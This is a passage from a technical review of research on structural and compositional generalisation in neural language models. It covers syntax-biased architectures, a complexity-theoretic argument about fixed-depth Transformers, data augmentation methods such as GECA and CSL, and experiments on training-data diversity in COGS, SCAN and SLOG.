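| Ordinary Transformer, baseline for Pushdown Layers | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| Pushdown Layers | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary Transformer, baseline for TreeReg | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| TreeReg | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| TreeReg with random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 |

The last row is a control that uses random trees. They brought no gain on the SG suites, so the improvement there depends on correct syntax, but they produced almost half of the gain on BLiMP. *Pushdown Layers* has no such control. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar finding for models that write out a tree along with the words. These models did much worse on the SG suites when every tree branched only to the left or only to the right than they did with real parses.

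These tests use ordinary constructions and do not withhold particular combinations from training, so they can't show whether the gain is in new words, new positions or greater depth. They do show that the methods need less training data. Pushdown Layers trained on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia did better on the SG suites than an ordinary Transformer trained on 40 million.

TreeReg's effect was smaller on Sheared Llama, a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. When Nandi and colleagues trained it further on newspaper text, adding TreeReg raised its SG score from 83.9 to 85.5 per cent. TreeReg made more difference when they fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On MoNLI, a test designed to expose shortcuts in this task, the model scored 50.3 per cent before fine-tuning and 1.9 per cent after fine-tuning without TreeReg. With TreeReg it scored 43.5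 per cent, so the method prevented most of the drop.

### A stack without parse trees

Both methods need a good parser, which many languages lack. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, avoid the need for a parser by replacing attention with a stack in one or two layers of a five-layer Transformer. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested phrases because the last one to open is the first to close.

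A normal stack either stores an item (a push) or removes one (a pop), and ordinary training cannot gradually adjust such all-or-nothing choices. A differentiable stack blends the results of the two actions. If the network weights a push at 0.7 and a pop at 0.3, the new contents are a 70:30 mixture of what each would have produced. A more elaborate version, the nondeterministic stack, tracks all possible sequences of actions, so the model doesn't have to settle on one analysis halfway through a sentence.

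DuSell and Cotterell trained models with about 200,000 parameters on the question task, five times each. The Transformer with one nondeterministic stack layer gave the complete correct question an average probability of 32 per cent, whereas earlier models typically got none completely right. The ordinary Transformer usually started with the right verb, but its complete outputs more often followed the rule of moving the first auxiliary. The researchers chose training settings by the loss on familiar examples, so they did not tune the models on the new sentences.

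The stack did not produce a general preference for structure. In the tense task, it helped more than any other change DuSell and Cotterell tried, but the model still made verbs agree with the nearest noun more often than with the subject. A second stack layer helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They point out that a stack is also poorly suited to part of the job, because it returns items in reverse order, while the answer has to repeat most of the input in its original order.

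### The argument that no fixed-depth Transformer can succeed

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, argues that changes like these can never be enough. The argument begins with two postulates about what researchers mean by structural generalisation:

- Structure is compositional, which means that a finite set of operations combines parts into wholes.
- Generalisation is unbounded, which means that a system must be right about every new combination, at any depth.

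Wei turns these into a definition. There is a finite set M of values, and a finite set of operations that each take one or more values from M and return another. Expressions and their values are then as follows:

```
expressions:  any a in M
              any g(e1, ..., ek), where g is an operation and e1, ..., ek are expressions

values:       val(a) = a
              val(g(e1, ..., ek)) = g(val(e1), ..., val(ek))
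```

A system has structural generalisation over these operations if and only if it gives the correct value for every expression. A program with hand-written rules meets this definition. Wei asks whether a Transformer can learn to meet it from a finite set of examples.

The proof uses a fragment of English with only two values, true and false:

```
either both true and it is not the case that false or false

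it is not the case that false   → true
both true and true              → true
either true or false            → true
```

Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Circuits for these problems can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. A Transformer has the same number of layers for every input, and with limited numerical precision it can only compute functions in the class TC⁰, whose circuits have a fixed depth. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth Transformer with limited precision can evaluate every sentence of this fragment, or of any language that contains it.

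A model that writes out intermediate steps can escape this limit, because it runs again for each symbol it writes. With weights set by hand, such a model can simulate any computer program. For learned weights, Wei relies on a 2026 result by Kraus and colleagues, which assumes an idealised account of learning, a finite set of symbols and standard position encodings. Under these conditions, anything the model can learn to extend to longer inputs is still in TC⁰. Wei concludes that Transformers cannot learn structural generalisation even if they write out their steps. The paper only sketches its proofs.

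### How far the theorem explains the failures

The theorem shows that working out whether a nested sentence is true is hard, but COGS and SLOG require a logical form, which a model may be able to write without evaluating anything. The values in the definition also come from a finite set, whereas the number of possible logical forms is unlimited. Wei lists as an open question which categories of COGS and SLOG are hard in this sense.

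Even for a task that is hard in this sense, the theorem does not predict failure on any finite benchmark. A large enough circuit of fixed depth can store the answers to any finite set of questions, so a Transformer could in principle be right at every nesting depth up to 12, or up to 1,000. Wei concludes from this that a perfect score would not prove that a model had learned the rule, which is true of finite tests of any system, including people. The theorem also does not give the nesting depth at which errors should begin, so it can't explain why small Transformers already fail on COGS sentences with three or more nested phrases.

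A limit on depth is even less relevant to structures in new positions. "The cake on the plate burned" is no more deeply nested than "Noah ate the cake on the plate", so such a limit does not explain why a model handles one and not the other. TreeReg provides more direct evidence, because the model trained with it chose the right verb in almost every question without any change to the architecture. The ordinary Transformer could therefore represent what this choice requires, but ordinary training did not produce that representation.

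Wei also uses the theorem to explain why the AM-Parser beats Transformers on SLOG. Its designers supplied the operations that build meanings, which Wei considers the hard half of the problem, so the parser only has to learn where to apply them. The systems do face different learning tasks, but BART also did very badly on the structural categories of COGS when it only had to predict syntax trees. That task belongs to the half Wei considers easier, and the theorem does not cover it.

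The result on intermediate steps depends heavily on the finite set of symbols. Kraus and colleagues also show that the limit disappears if the number of available symbols can grow with the input. Wei rejects a growing set of symbols because the first postulate requires finite means. But the postulate is about the language's operations, and it isn't obvious that it should also restrict the notation a model uses for its intermediate steps.

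Another possibility is to let a network repeat its layers more often for longer inputs and keep the intermediate results as vectors, without writing them down. Csordás and colleagues tested shared layers, but repeated them the same number of times for every input. Wei accepts that the theorem does not apply to a network that repeats its layers more for longer inputs, but cites work by Hahn and Rofin suggesting that learning could still be difficult. Hahn and Rofin found that training steers Transformers away from functions whose output often flips when a single input symbol changes, and evaluating nested formulas may be such a function. It is unknown whether repeated layers can overcome this.

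According to Wei, changing a Transformer's training without changing its architecture can only widen the range of inputs it handles correctly. Wei says the same of larger models, data augmentation, and a 2024 method by Lindemann, Koller and Titov that pretrains a model to perform syntactic transformations to strengthen its preference for structure. A wider range could still be enough for ordinary language, where deep nesting is rare. In practice, though, the range can be much narrower than the theorem allows. Wei cites Donatelli and Koller's observation that T5, after training on augmented data, handled nested prepositional phrases only up to the depth found in the added examples.

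## How does data augmentation produce new combinations, and when does it help?

The most direct remedy for a missing combination is to add it to the training data. If a model trains on a few hundred sentences like "The cake on the plate burned", a test of modified subjects is no longer out of distribution. The model then needs no built-in grammar or unusual architecture, so developers can use whichever architecture works best on ordinary text.

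The main difficulty in data augmentation is producing new sentences with correct outputs without a complete grammar of the language. Most methods recombine pieces of existing sentence-output pairs, from single words to whole phrases. The size of the pieces largely determines which kinds of new sentence a method can produce.

### Fragments that share a context

Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, proposed a simple rule known as GECA. If two fragments occur in the same context at least once, GECA treats them as interchangeable everywhere. A fragment can have gaps, so it can include a word in the command and the matching action in the output. On SCAN, the rule works like this:

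```
training data:
walk             → WALK
jump             → JUMP
walk left twice  → LTURN WALK LTURN WALK

new example:
jump left twice  → LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
```

The fragments "walk ... WALK" and "jump ... JUMP" share a context, because each can be a complete command with its complete answer. GECA therefore puts the "jump" fragment into the longer example, replacing every occurrence of "walk" and WALK. It needs no information about verbs or about which word is under test. On the add-jump training set of 12,620 examples, it produced 395 new ones, many of which were unrelated to "jump".

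The table gives accuracy in per cent for models without pretraining, averaged over ten runs. SCHOLAR is another collection of questions paired with SQL queries, similar in size to GeoQuery.

| Test | Without GECA | With GECA |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 0 | 87 |
| SCAN, around right | 0 | 82 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns, SQL | 39 | 49 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns, logical forms | 62 | 65 |
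| GeoQuery, new questions, SQL | 68 | 68 |
| GeoQuery, new questions, logical forms | 76 | 78 |
| SCHOLAR, new query patterns | 3 | 3 |
| SCHOLAR, new questions | 57 | 56 |

The large gain on "jump" depends on three training examples, the bare commands "walk", "run" and "look", which are the only ones that share a context with "jump". Andreas notes that without them, GECA would produce no new "jump" commands and test accuracy would fall to zero. On SCHOLAR, GECA finds little to exchange because the queries are nested about half as deeply as GeoQuery's and seldom reuse the same parts.

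### Single words

Another approach is to add new words. In *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) copied existing words and their output symbols. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "walk0 left twice", with WALK0 replacing WALK in the answer. The new examples don't include any of the missing "jump" commands, but are meant to discourage memorisation. In the add-jump training set, only four verbs occur with "around left", so a model can learn each case separately. Adding verbs gives the model more to memorise without making the general rule harder to learn.

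The procedure first has to match words with their output symbols. It pairs "walk" with WALK if WALK appears in the output exactly when "walk" appears in the command. COGS needs a looser test because "walk" and "walked" have the same symbol in the logical form.

With 15 invented words, a small Transformer without pretraining improved from 3.5 to 63.7 per cent on add-jump. An LSTM reached only 3.3 per cent there, although its score on "around right" rose from 10 to 98 per cent. On COGS, the Transformer improved from 76.1 to 80.1 per cent, and all but a fraction of a point of that gain came from lexical cases. Its score stayed at zero on modified phrases in new positions and below 1 per cent on deeper nesting. Jiang and colleagues also saw no improvement on SCAN's MCD splits, where whole phrases, not just words, have to appear in new places.

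In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) increased the number of copies and added GeoQuery. They again trained small Transformers from scratch, for the same number of steps in every condition. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its column headings show how many times larger the augmented vocabulary of copied words is.

| Test | No copies | 2 times | 20 times | 200 times |
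|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 3.5 | 77.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| SCAN, around right | 19.9 | 73.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 42.4 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| GeoQuery, new questions | 64.5 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 65.5 |

Adding copies nearly solves SCAN, where the only difficulty is a new use of a known word. GeoQuery has other difficulties, and there the gain is at most about five points, and the largest number of copies did not give the best result.

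Zhou and colleagues examined the vectors the model had learned for four SCAN verbs. Without copies, "jump" was far from "walk", "look" and "run" along the direction in which the vocabulary varied most. With 20 times as many words, all four were close together along that direction. This fits the idea that the model had come to treat "jump" as one verb among others, though four words are a small sample.

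They also tried copying the entire vocabulary, including words such as "twice" and "and", so that no step has to identify the verbs. This method, AugZero, raised accuracy on "around right" from 19.9 to 95.5 per cent. On GeoQuery's new query patterns, the gain was only 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

Real words can also change places. Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, describe a method called LexSym that swaps two words of the same type throughout an example, along with everything that expresses their meanings. Swapping is safer than replacing one word with another, as an example with pictures makes clear:

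```
picture:      one yellow object, one green object
question:     How many yellow objects?        answer: 1

replacement:  two green objects
              How many green objects?         answer: 1   (wrong)

swap:         one green object, one yellow object
              How many green objects?         answer: 1   (right)
```

Akyürek and Andreas prove that a swap always gives a correct example if the lexicon correctly records the symbols' types and which symbols mean the same thing, and if an example's correctness depends only on those facts. The proof doesn't require knowing the grammar that combines the words. To build the lexicon automatically, LexSym uses a statistical alignment model to find words and output symbols that correspond, and gives two words the same type if they occur in an identical context.

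Ordinary recurrent networks and Transformers trained with LexSym reportedly achieve results on COGS comparable to those of specialised architectures. But LexSym swaps only single symbols, so it cannot produce examples longer than those in the training set or turn a plain subject into a modified one.

### Whole phrases

A method that exchanges phrases can change the structure of a sentence. *SUBS* (2022) treats a query as a tree and exchanges subtrees together with the words that express them. On GeoQuery, two subtrees are interchangeable if they have the same outermost operation. For example, "the largest state" and "the largest city in Texas" both correspond to subtrees that begin with "largest", so one can take the other's place:

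```
What is the population of [the largest state]?
What is the population of [the largest city in Texas]?
```

The new phrase can be longer or more deeply nested than the old one, which is impossible when swapping only single words. However, the method requires a mapping between words and subtrees, and someone has to define the categories for each dataset. *SUBS* uses the augmented data to train either an LSTM or the pretrained Transformer BART.

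The Compositional Structure Learner (CSL) goes further and learns a grammar that can generate any number of new examples. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, developed it from the grammar in NQG-T5, the system that tries a grammar first and falls back on T5. CSL begins with one rule for each training pair and then looks for more general rules to replace them:

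```
jump and walk → JUMP WALK   and   walk → WALK
    give:  jump and X → JUMP X

jump and X → JUMP X         and   jump → JUMP
    give:  Y and X → Y X
```

X and Y can stand for phrases of any length, so the last rule also covers "jump twice and walk around left". The search accepts a new rule only if the grammar can still produce every training pair and the following score goes down:

```
score = sum over all rules α → β of
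        |α| + |β| − k₁ ln p(α | β) − k₂ ln p(β | α)
```

α is the rule's input side, β is its output side, and |α| and |β| are their weighted lengths. The term p(α | β) is the share of training examples with β in the output that also have α in the input, and p(β | α) is the reverse. The constants k₁ and k₂ weight these shares. The score therefore favours a small grammar whose rules pair input and output patterns that regularly occur together. For SCAN, the search finds a grammar of 20 rules.

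CSL then learns how likely each rule is to fill each slot of another rule, and samples 100,000 new pairs. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter version of T5 on roughly equal amounts of original and sampled data. They compared this model with T5 alone and with T5 trained on GECA's examples. One of their tests, SMCalFlow-CS, contains requests that people wrote for a digital assistant. Almost all the training requests concern either calendar events or a company's staff structure, while the cross-domain test requests involve both, as in "create an event with my manager". In the version shown here, only eight training examples combine the two.

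| Test | T5 | T5 and GECA | T5 and CSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add jump | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| SCAN, turn left | 62.0 | 57.6 | 100 |
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 10.5 | 99.2 |
| SCAN, MCD splits | 15.4 | 22.8 | 99.4 |
| COGS | 89.8 | not run | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 84.8 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| GeoQuery, high compound divergence | 69.2 | 66.5 | 74.9 |
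| GeoQuery, longer queries | 41.8 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain | 34.7 | not run | 51.6 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, single domain | 84.7 | not run | 83.5 |

Unlike the methods that only change words, CSL helps models generalize to new structures. T5 trained with its samples scored well above what it could have reached on COGS through the lexical categories alone. But the researchers aided this result by converting the logical forms to a notation without variables, which CSL's rules cannot handle, and by making the sampling for COGS favour deeply nested examples.

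The gains on human-written questions are smaller but still substantial wherever the test contains new combinations. There is almost no gain on the standard GeoQuery split, and a loss of about one point on single-domain requests. Annotation problems may explain many of the remaining errors on these requests, since about 60 per cent of a sample of 20 involved ambiguous or inconsistent annotations.

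The method failed entirely on CFQ because CSL could not find a grammar that covered enough of the data. Rules that only insert phrases into slots do not express some of the relations in CFQ well. For example, "edited and directed" has the same query as "directed and edited", and the query for a question about who edited two films repeats the verb's meaning once for each film.

### Does the model still have to generalise?

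Like Conklin and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues object that most augmentation methods make the test easier by creating data that resemble it. A good score may then show that the method found the missing combinations, but be little evidence of how the model would treat other ones. To test this, they augmented the add-jump training set, then added a new verb as the bare command "dax" with the action DAX, as often as the bare "jump" command occurs, and tested the models on commands such as "dax around left twice". In Recombine, a related method, a neural model learns how to recombine examples.

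| Augmentation | "jump" | "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| GECA | 87 | 6.3 |
| Recombine | 88 | 7.9 |
| Invented word copies | 63.7 | 65.4 |

The model learned how to use "jump" from GECA's examples, but they hardly helped it with "dax", another verb in the same situation. The invented copies helped equally with both verbs. The comparison is flawed because Andreas reported GECA's 87 per cent for an LSTM, while the "dax" experiment used a Transformer. Even so, 6.3 per cent on "dax" is low enough to support the objection.

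Similarly, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), whose experiments Moisio and colleagues discuss, added some of the test sentences whose subjects have modifiers to the COGS training set. This made the task easier, because the model now only had to put new words into a structure it had seen in training.

For someone who wants a working system, this may not matter. If "dax" appears on its own in the training data before augmentation, GECA can generate its other uses as it does for "jump". But the developer has to repeat augmentation and training whenever the vocabulary grows. That is practical for a database whose terms change once a year, but not for a system that must handle a word its user has just invented. MLC doesn't need this retraining because it takes word meanings from its input.

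New structures raise the same issue. T5 did not handle nesting beyond the depth in its augmented data, so developers have to decide how deep the added examples should go. CSL's grammar can nest phrases without limit, but T5 learns from a finite sample of its output. A developer who knows that users rarely go beyond five levels can sample examples a little deeper than that.

A model trained on augmented data can do more than repeat what it has seen. GECA generated only 5 per cent of the add-jump test commands in full and 1 per cent of those for "around right", so the model still had to assemble most of the complete commands itself. GECA mostly supplied smaller combinations. Before augmentation, the training data contained 83 per cent of the pairs of symbols that occur together in the add-jump test examples, and afterwards it contained 96 per cent.

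CSL provides better evidence, because its grammar cannot generate every test input. In the version of SMCalFlow-CS with eight cross-domain training examples, the grammar could generate only 6.6 per cent of the cross-domain test requests. On the rest, CSL's samples still raised T5's accuracy from 33.4 to 50.1 per cent. On GeoQuery's longer queries, accuracy on questions the grammar could not generate rose from 35.4 to 61.3 per cent. T5 must therefore have learned something from the samples that it could apply beyond the grammar. This version of T5 was extensively pretrained, so the result may not hold for a small model trained from scratch.

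### Wrong examples and the wrong sample

Recombination can produce false examples. GECA's rule is that fragments sharing a context can be swapped, which Andreas calls "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language. The noun "record" and the verb "record" are spelled the same, so the rule can treat nouns and verbs in general as interchangeable. Augmentation helps when such errors do less harm than the shortage of data did.

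GECA's error rate depends heavily on the dataset. Of 100 examples it produced for GeoQuery, 96 were grammatical and 98 had a query that matched the question. One faulty example was a question about the population of the area of the largest state. Of 100 sentences it produced from English Wikipedia, 79 were grammatical but only 51 made sense. One sentence placed an ancient stone monument in the night sky. Some errors are harmless because no user will ever type a nonsensical question, but others may reduce accuracy. In the comparison with CSL, GECA lowered T5's score by two points or more on four of the eight splits, and Qiu and colleagues attribute such losses to incorrect examples.

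A safer procedure, called back-translation, generates the output first. Logical forms and database queries have known grammars, so a program can produce any number of valid ones. A second model, trained on the original pairs to predict inputs from outputs, then writes a sentence for each. This requires no alignment between words and symbols, and any mistakes are in the sentence rather than in the form of the output. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) applies back-translation to T5 and reports better results than GECA.

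The outputs still have to come from some distribution. The obvious choices are to imitate the training data, to imitate the test data, or to sample the grammar's options uniformly. The table shows what percentage of the adjacent symbol pairs in the test outputs, and of the complete test outputs, appeared in the training data after each kind of sampling.

| Test outputs present in the training data | No augmentation | Like training | Like test | Uniform |
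|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, adjacent pairs | 88.7 | 93.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| COGS, complete outputs | 0 | 0 | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| GeoQuery, adjacent pairs | 74.8 | 85.9 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, complete outputs | 0 | 45.5 | 60.3 | 26.5 |
| SCAN length, complete outputs | 0 | 20.7 | 100 | 100 |

Sampling from the test distribution requires knowledge that an out-of-distribution test is supposed to withhold. On COGS, uniform sampling supplies nearly all the adjacent pairs that test-distribution sampling does but almost none of the complete test outputs, so the objection that it recovers the test set is much weaker. On SCAN's length split, the objection applies to both methods, because each puts every test output into the training data and the model no longer has to produce an action sequence longer than any it has seen.

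Uniform sampling worked less well for CSL. When Qiu and colleagues ignored the learned probabilities and chose rules uniformly, T5's score fell from 99.5 to 91.4 per cent on COGS and from 99.2 to 42.0 per cent on SCAN's length split. CSL's grammar has only one category of phrase, so its rules allow a verb to fill a noun's slot, and preventing this likely depends on the learned probabilities.

The effect was reversed on cross-domain SMCalFlow-CS requests, where uniform sampling raised the score from 51.6 to 63.1 per cent. The learned probabilities reflect the training data, in which cross-domain requests are very rare. They produced about 1,100 such requests in 100,000 samples, whereas uniform sampling produced nearly 18,000. A generator that imitates its training data too closely therefore adds few of the combinations that augmentation is meant to supply.

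### Altered sentences in natural language inference

Ordinary English comes with no logical form to recombine, so augmentation often changes sentences by rule or by hand. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model that relies on shared words will wrongly predict that "The actor saw the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer saw the actor".

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, found that BERT often ignored word order after fine-tuning on MNLI, a large inference dataset. They added syntactically altered versions of MNLI sentences to the training data. Swapping the subject and object worked best, raising accuracy from 28 to 73 per cent on test pairs that depend on word order without changing accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test. Accuracy also improved on constructions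 other than the one they had altered.

"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" argues that BERT had already learned the relevant syntax in pretraining, and that MNLI contained too few examples in which it mattered. If so, augmentation worked differently here than in COGS. It trained the model to use a distinction it could already represent, which may be why the benefit spread further than GECA's did from "jump" to "dax".

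In counterfactual augmentation, people rather than rules edit the examples. Annotators change each example just enough to change its correct answer, which should teach the model which features matter. The effect on out-of-distribution tests has been mixed, and Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The features that annotators change are reliable, but a model that concentrates on them may fail to learn other reliable features that nobody changed. The edits can also strengthen a misleading pattern. For example, if annotators usually create a contradiction by inserting "not", the model may learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He conclude that annotators would need to edit examples in more varied ways.

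## Which properties of the training data make a new structure learnable?

A model may score better after augmentation only because the training data now includes the combination that was missing. To find out which properties of the data make generalisation possible, researchers keep the tested construction out of training, change something else in the data and see whether accuracy on that construction changes. They also try to control for the amount of data, because a larger training set might help regardless of its content.

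### More verbs in the same amount of data

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, replaced part of SCAN's add-jump training set with commands that use new verbs such as "swim" and "clap". The training set did not grow, "jump" still appeared only as a command on its own, and the test commands stayed the same. As the number of verbs increased, the accuracy of ordinary small Transformers and LSTMs rose until it was nearly perfect. A Transformer could do well with only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original training set. The gains that Zhou and colleagues later got from copied verbs therefore don't depend on having more data.

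Each new verb has to appear in several commands. In one version of the training set, 10% of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, 30% had ten and the rest had one. The models performed poorly on this version, although milder imbalances did not hurt performance. A single composed command gives the model little evidence that a verb behaves like the others.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether the benefit survives further training on poorer data. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 commands each, then trained it further on the original SCAN set. When this second stage updated all the weights, the model did very badly on "jump". When it updated only the word vectors and the output layer, accuracy was nearly perfect. They argue that the frozen layers already contain the rules, so the model only has to give "jump" a vector like those of the verbs it knows. In their main experiment,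 adding verbs also moved the vector for "jump" closer to those of the other verbs, as Zhou and colleagues found too.

Larger models generally did worse on "jump", even though every size was almost perfect on a random split of SCAN. With few verbs, a large model may memorise the commands. Adding verbs reduced this overfitting.

### Counting the ways to build a noun phrase

Kim and Linzen concluded from COGS that Transformers and LSTMs find combining structures harder than using words in new places, and *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* makes the same claim. Moisio and colleagues argue that the comparison was uneven because the COGS training set has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase.

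They call the number of such ways the type diversity of noun phrases. More generally, type diversity is the number of different constructions in the training data that build a given kind of phrase. These constructions all build noun phrases:

```
determiner + noun              a cat, the dog
name                           Emma
with a prepositional phrase    a cat on a mat
with a participial phrase      a dog eating a bone
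with a relative clause         a mouse that walked
```

Adding "a cup on a table" to the training data gives the model new words but no new construction, so type diversity stays the same. Adding phrases like "a dog eating a bone" raises type diversity by one. The measure also applies to single words, with each verb counting as one construction. On this view, the experiment with "swim" and "clap" raised the type diversity of verbs.

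The hypothesis is that a model learns to treat noun phrases as interchangeable when it sees many kinds of them in the same positions. It should then accept "the cake on the plate" as a subject, even if prepositional phrases modified only objects in the training data.

Experiments with participial phrases support this. Wu and colleagues added sentences such as "A man painting the spaceship froze" to COGS to test whether unfamiliar position numbers and word order made modified subjects difficult. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version in which participial phrases modify only subjects. If position were the main problem, this version should help as much as the original, because it puts modifiers where the test sentences have them. The table gives a small Transformer's accuracy, in per cent, on prepositional phrases in the subject.

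| Participial phrases in training | With their own symbol in the logical form | With the same symbol as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | not applicable |
| In subjects and objects | 32.0 | 83.8 |
| In subjects only | 0.2 | 81.8 |

When participial phrases have their own symbol, they help only if they occur in both positions. Prepositional phrases also occur as objects, and without this overlap the model has little evidence that the two belong to the same type. When participial and prepositional phrases share a symbol, "painting" is in effect another preposition, so the model only has to use "on" and "in" in a structure it already knows. The 32.0 is an average over runs that vary widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6.

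These results are also relevant to the cellular automaton's failure on modified subjects. Wei attributes that failure to training data in which no noun to the left of the verb has a prepositional phrase. Putting a different kind of modifier there was not enough, at least for a Transformer.

### From 2 to 92 per cent

Moisio and colleagues then added one construction after another to COGS, but never put prepositional phrases in the subject. They trained small Transformers from scratch with 12 random seeds and ignored the order of the conjuncts when scoring. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it, and the last column gives accuracy in per cent with its standard deviation.

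| Added to the training set | Example | Prepositional phrase on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the old kinds | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat on a mat. | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| Participial phrases in objects | A dog eating a bone saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| Adjectives | A big dog saw a small mouse. | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
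| Relative clauses | A dog saw a mouse that walked. | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| Plurals | Big dogs saw cats. | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| Other tenses | Big dogs see cats. | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
| Two invented constructions | Big dogs a1 a bone see cats. | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

The additions made the training set about 60 per cent larger. The first row controls for this by enlarging the original set by 60 per cent with sentences made by swapping words in existing ones. Accuracy fell from 2.1 to 1.7 per cent, so the amount of data doesn't explain the rise with the additions.

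Tenses are a second control. They add nothing to noun phrases, so the hypothesis predicts no effect, and the four-point gain from adding them is well within the variation between runs. But the nine-point gain from adjectives is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence for a contrast with tenses comes mostly from relative clauses, which added 29 points. The researchers added the constructions cumulatively in one fixed order, so the table can't show how much each would have contributed by itself.

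The natural constructions raised accuracy only to about 73 per cent, and invented ones produced the rest of the gain. In "dogs a1 a bone", the made-up word "a1" links two nouns, just as "on" does in "a cat on a mat". The logical forms are also alike, except that the invented constructions have their own symbols. The invented constructions' resemblance to prepositional phrases may therefore have mattered more than the increase in the number of constructions. Misra and Mahowald found that language models can learn the pattern of "a beautiful five days" without seeing it in training if the data contain related phrases such as "the beautiful five days". Moisio and colleagues suspect that here too, the close similarity of the two patterns matters more than diversity.

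### Words and structures under equal conditions

COGS does not allow a fair comparison of lexical and structural generalisation, because it has so many more words than structures. Moisio and colleagues made one by extending SCAN. They withheld one item at each of three levels, apart from a single simple example:

```
level     withheld item   its only training example
verb      jump            jump → JUMP
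phrase    opposite        walk opposite right → RTURN RTURN WALK
command   vp2vp3vp1       vp2vp3vp1 walk look run → LOOK AND RUN AND WALK
```

The made-up word "vp2vp3vp1" is an instruction to carry out the second of three phrases, then the third, then the first. The test sentences use the withheld items in longer commands, such as "walk around left and run opposite right".

At each level, they varied the number of other invented items in the training data, adding up to 90 new verbs, 90 new phrase constructions and 16 new command constructions. The combinations gave 120 training sets of nearly equal size. They trained Transformers with about a million parameters on each set, using 14 random seeds.

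Accuracy on the withheld item rose from between 0 and 3 per cent with little diversity at the relevant level to between 60 and 90 per cent with a lot. The rise looked similar for the verb and the two structures, which suggests that structure is not inherently harder to learn.

However, the two structures are more like words than those in COGS are, because each has its own marker. A model can learn a vector for "opposite" much as it does for "jump". A modified subject in COGS has no such marker, because "on" is the same word whether it modifies a subject or an object. The experiment shows that diversity affects the learning of a rule tied to a new word as it affects the learning of "jump", but it is weaker evidence about familiar phrases in new positions.

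Increasing one kind of diversity could also hurt another kind of generalisation. With 90 added verbs and the fewest command constructions, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93 to 76 per cent as the number of added phrase constructions rose from 0 to 90. The training sets were all about the same size, so more constructions meant fewer examples of each. With 10 added verbs, the same change raised accuracy from 3 to 14 per cent. Other kinds of diversity can therefore partly make up for a shortage of verbs, but they reduce accuracy once there are enough verbs.

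Adding more constructions of the right kind also stopped helping after 60 additions, when accuracy on "opposite" levelled off or fell. By then the training sets contained every other possible construction that, like "opposite", produces three actions, so any further additions had longer outputs. Moisio and colleagues suggest that this explains the result, which again implies that the similarity of the added constructions matters as well as their number.

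### Uneven gains on SLOG

The same team added adjectives, participial phrases, plurals and tenses to SLOG and simplified the format of its logical forms. Average accuracy rose from 27.7 to 47.7 per cent, mostly because of the noun phrases. The average leaves out one category that was already easy and the three with nesting deeper than in training. Those three are practically impossible for these models because they require variable names that never occur in the training outputs. The experiments therefore can't show whether type diversity helps models handle deeper nesting.

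The gains differed widely even among categories that put a noun phrase in a new position:

| SLOG category | Before | After more kinds of noun phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Centre embedding, three deep | near 0 | about 80 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | near 0 | about 35 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 0.0 | 1.8 |

All three categories test the same type of phrase after the same training, so the number of noun-phrase constructions can't explain the differences between them. That number could still be an important cause of generalisation, even if we can't use it to predict which structures a model will learn.

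Adding tenses helped with questions that contain two events, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?" When every training sentence is in the same tense, the model can sometimes attach the tense to the wrong event and still choose the right words, and it gets little practice in telling the events apart. With eight tenses, it has to match each verb with its own event. Mistakes of this kind fell from 22.9 to 2.6 per cent of all errors in the category. The effect was largest when the data also contained more kinds of noun phrase. Plurals may have helped because a present-tense verb has to agree with its subject ("a mouse walks", "mice walk"), while a past-tense verb usually has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

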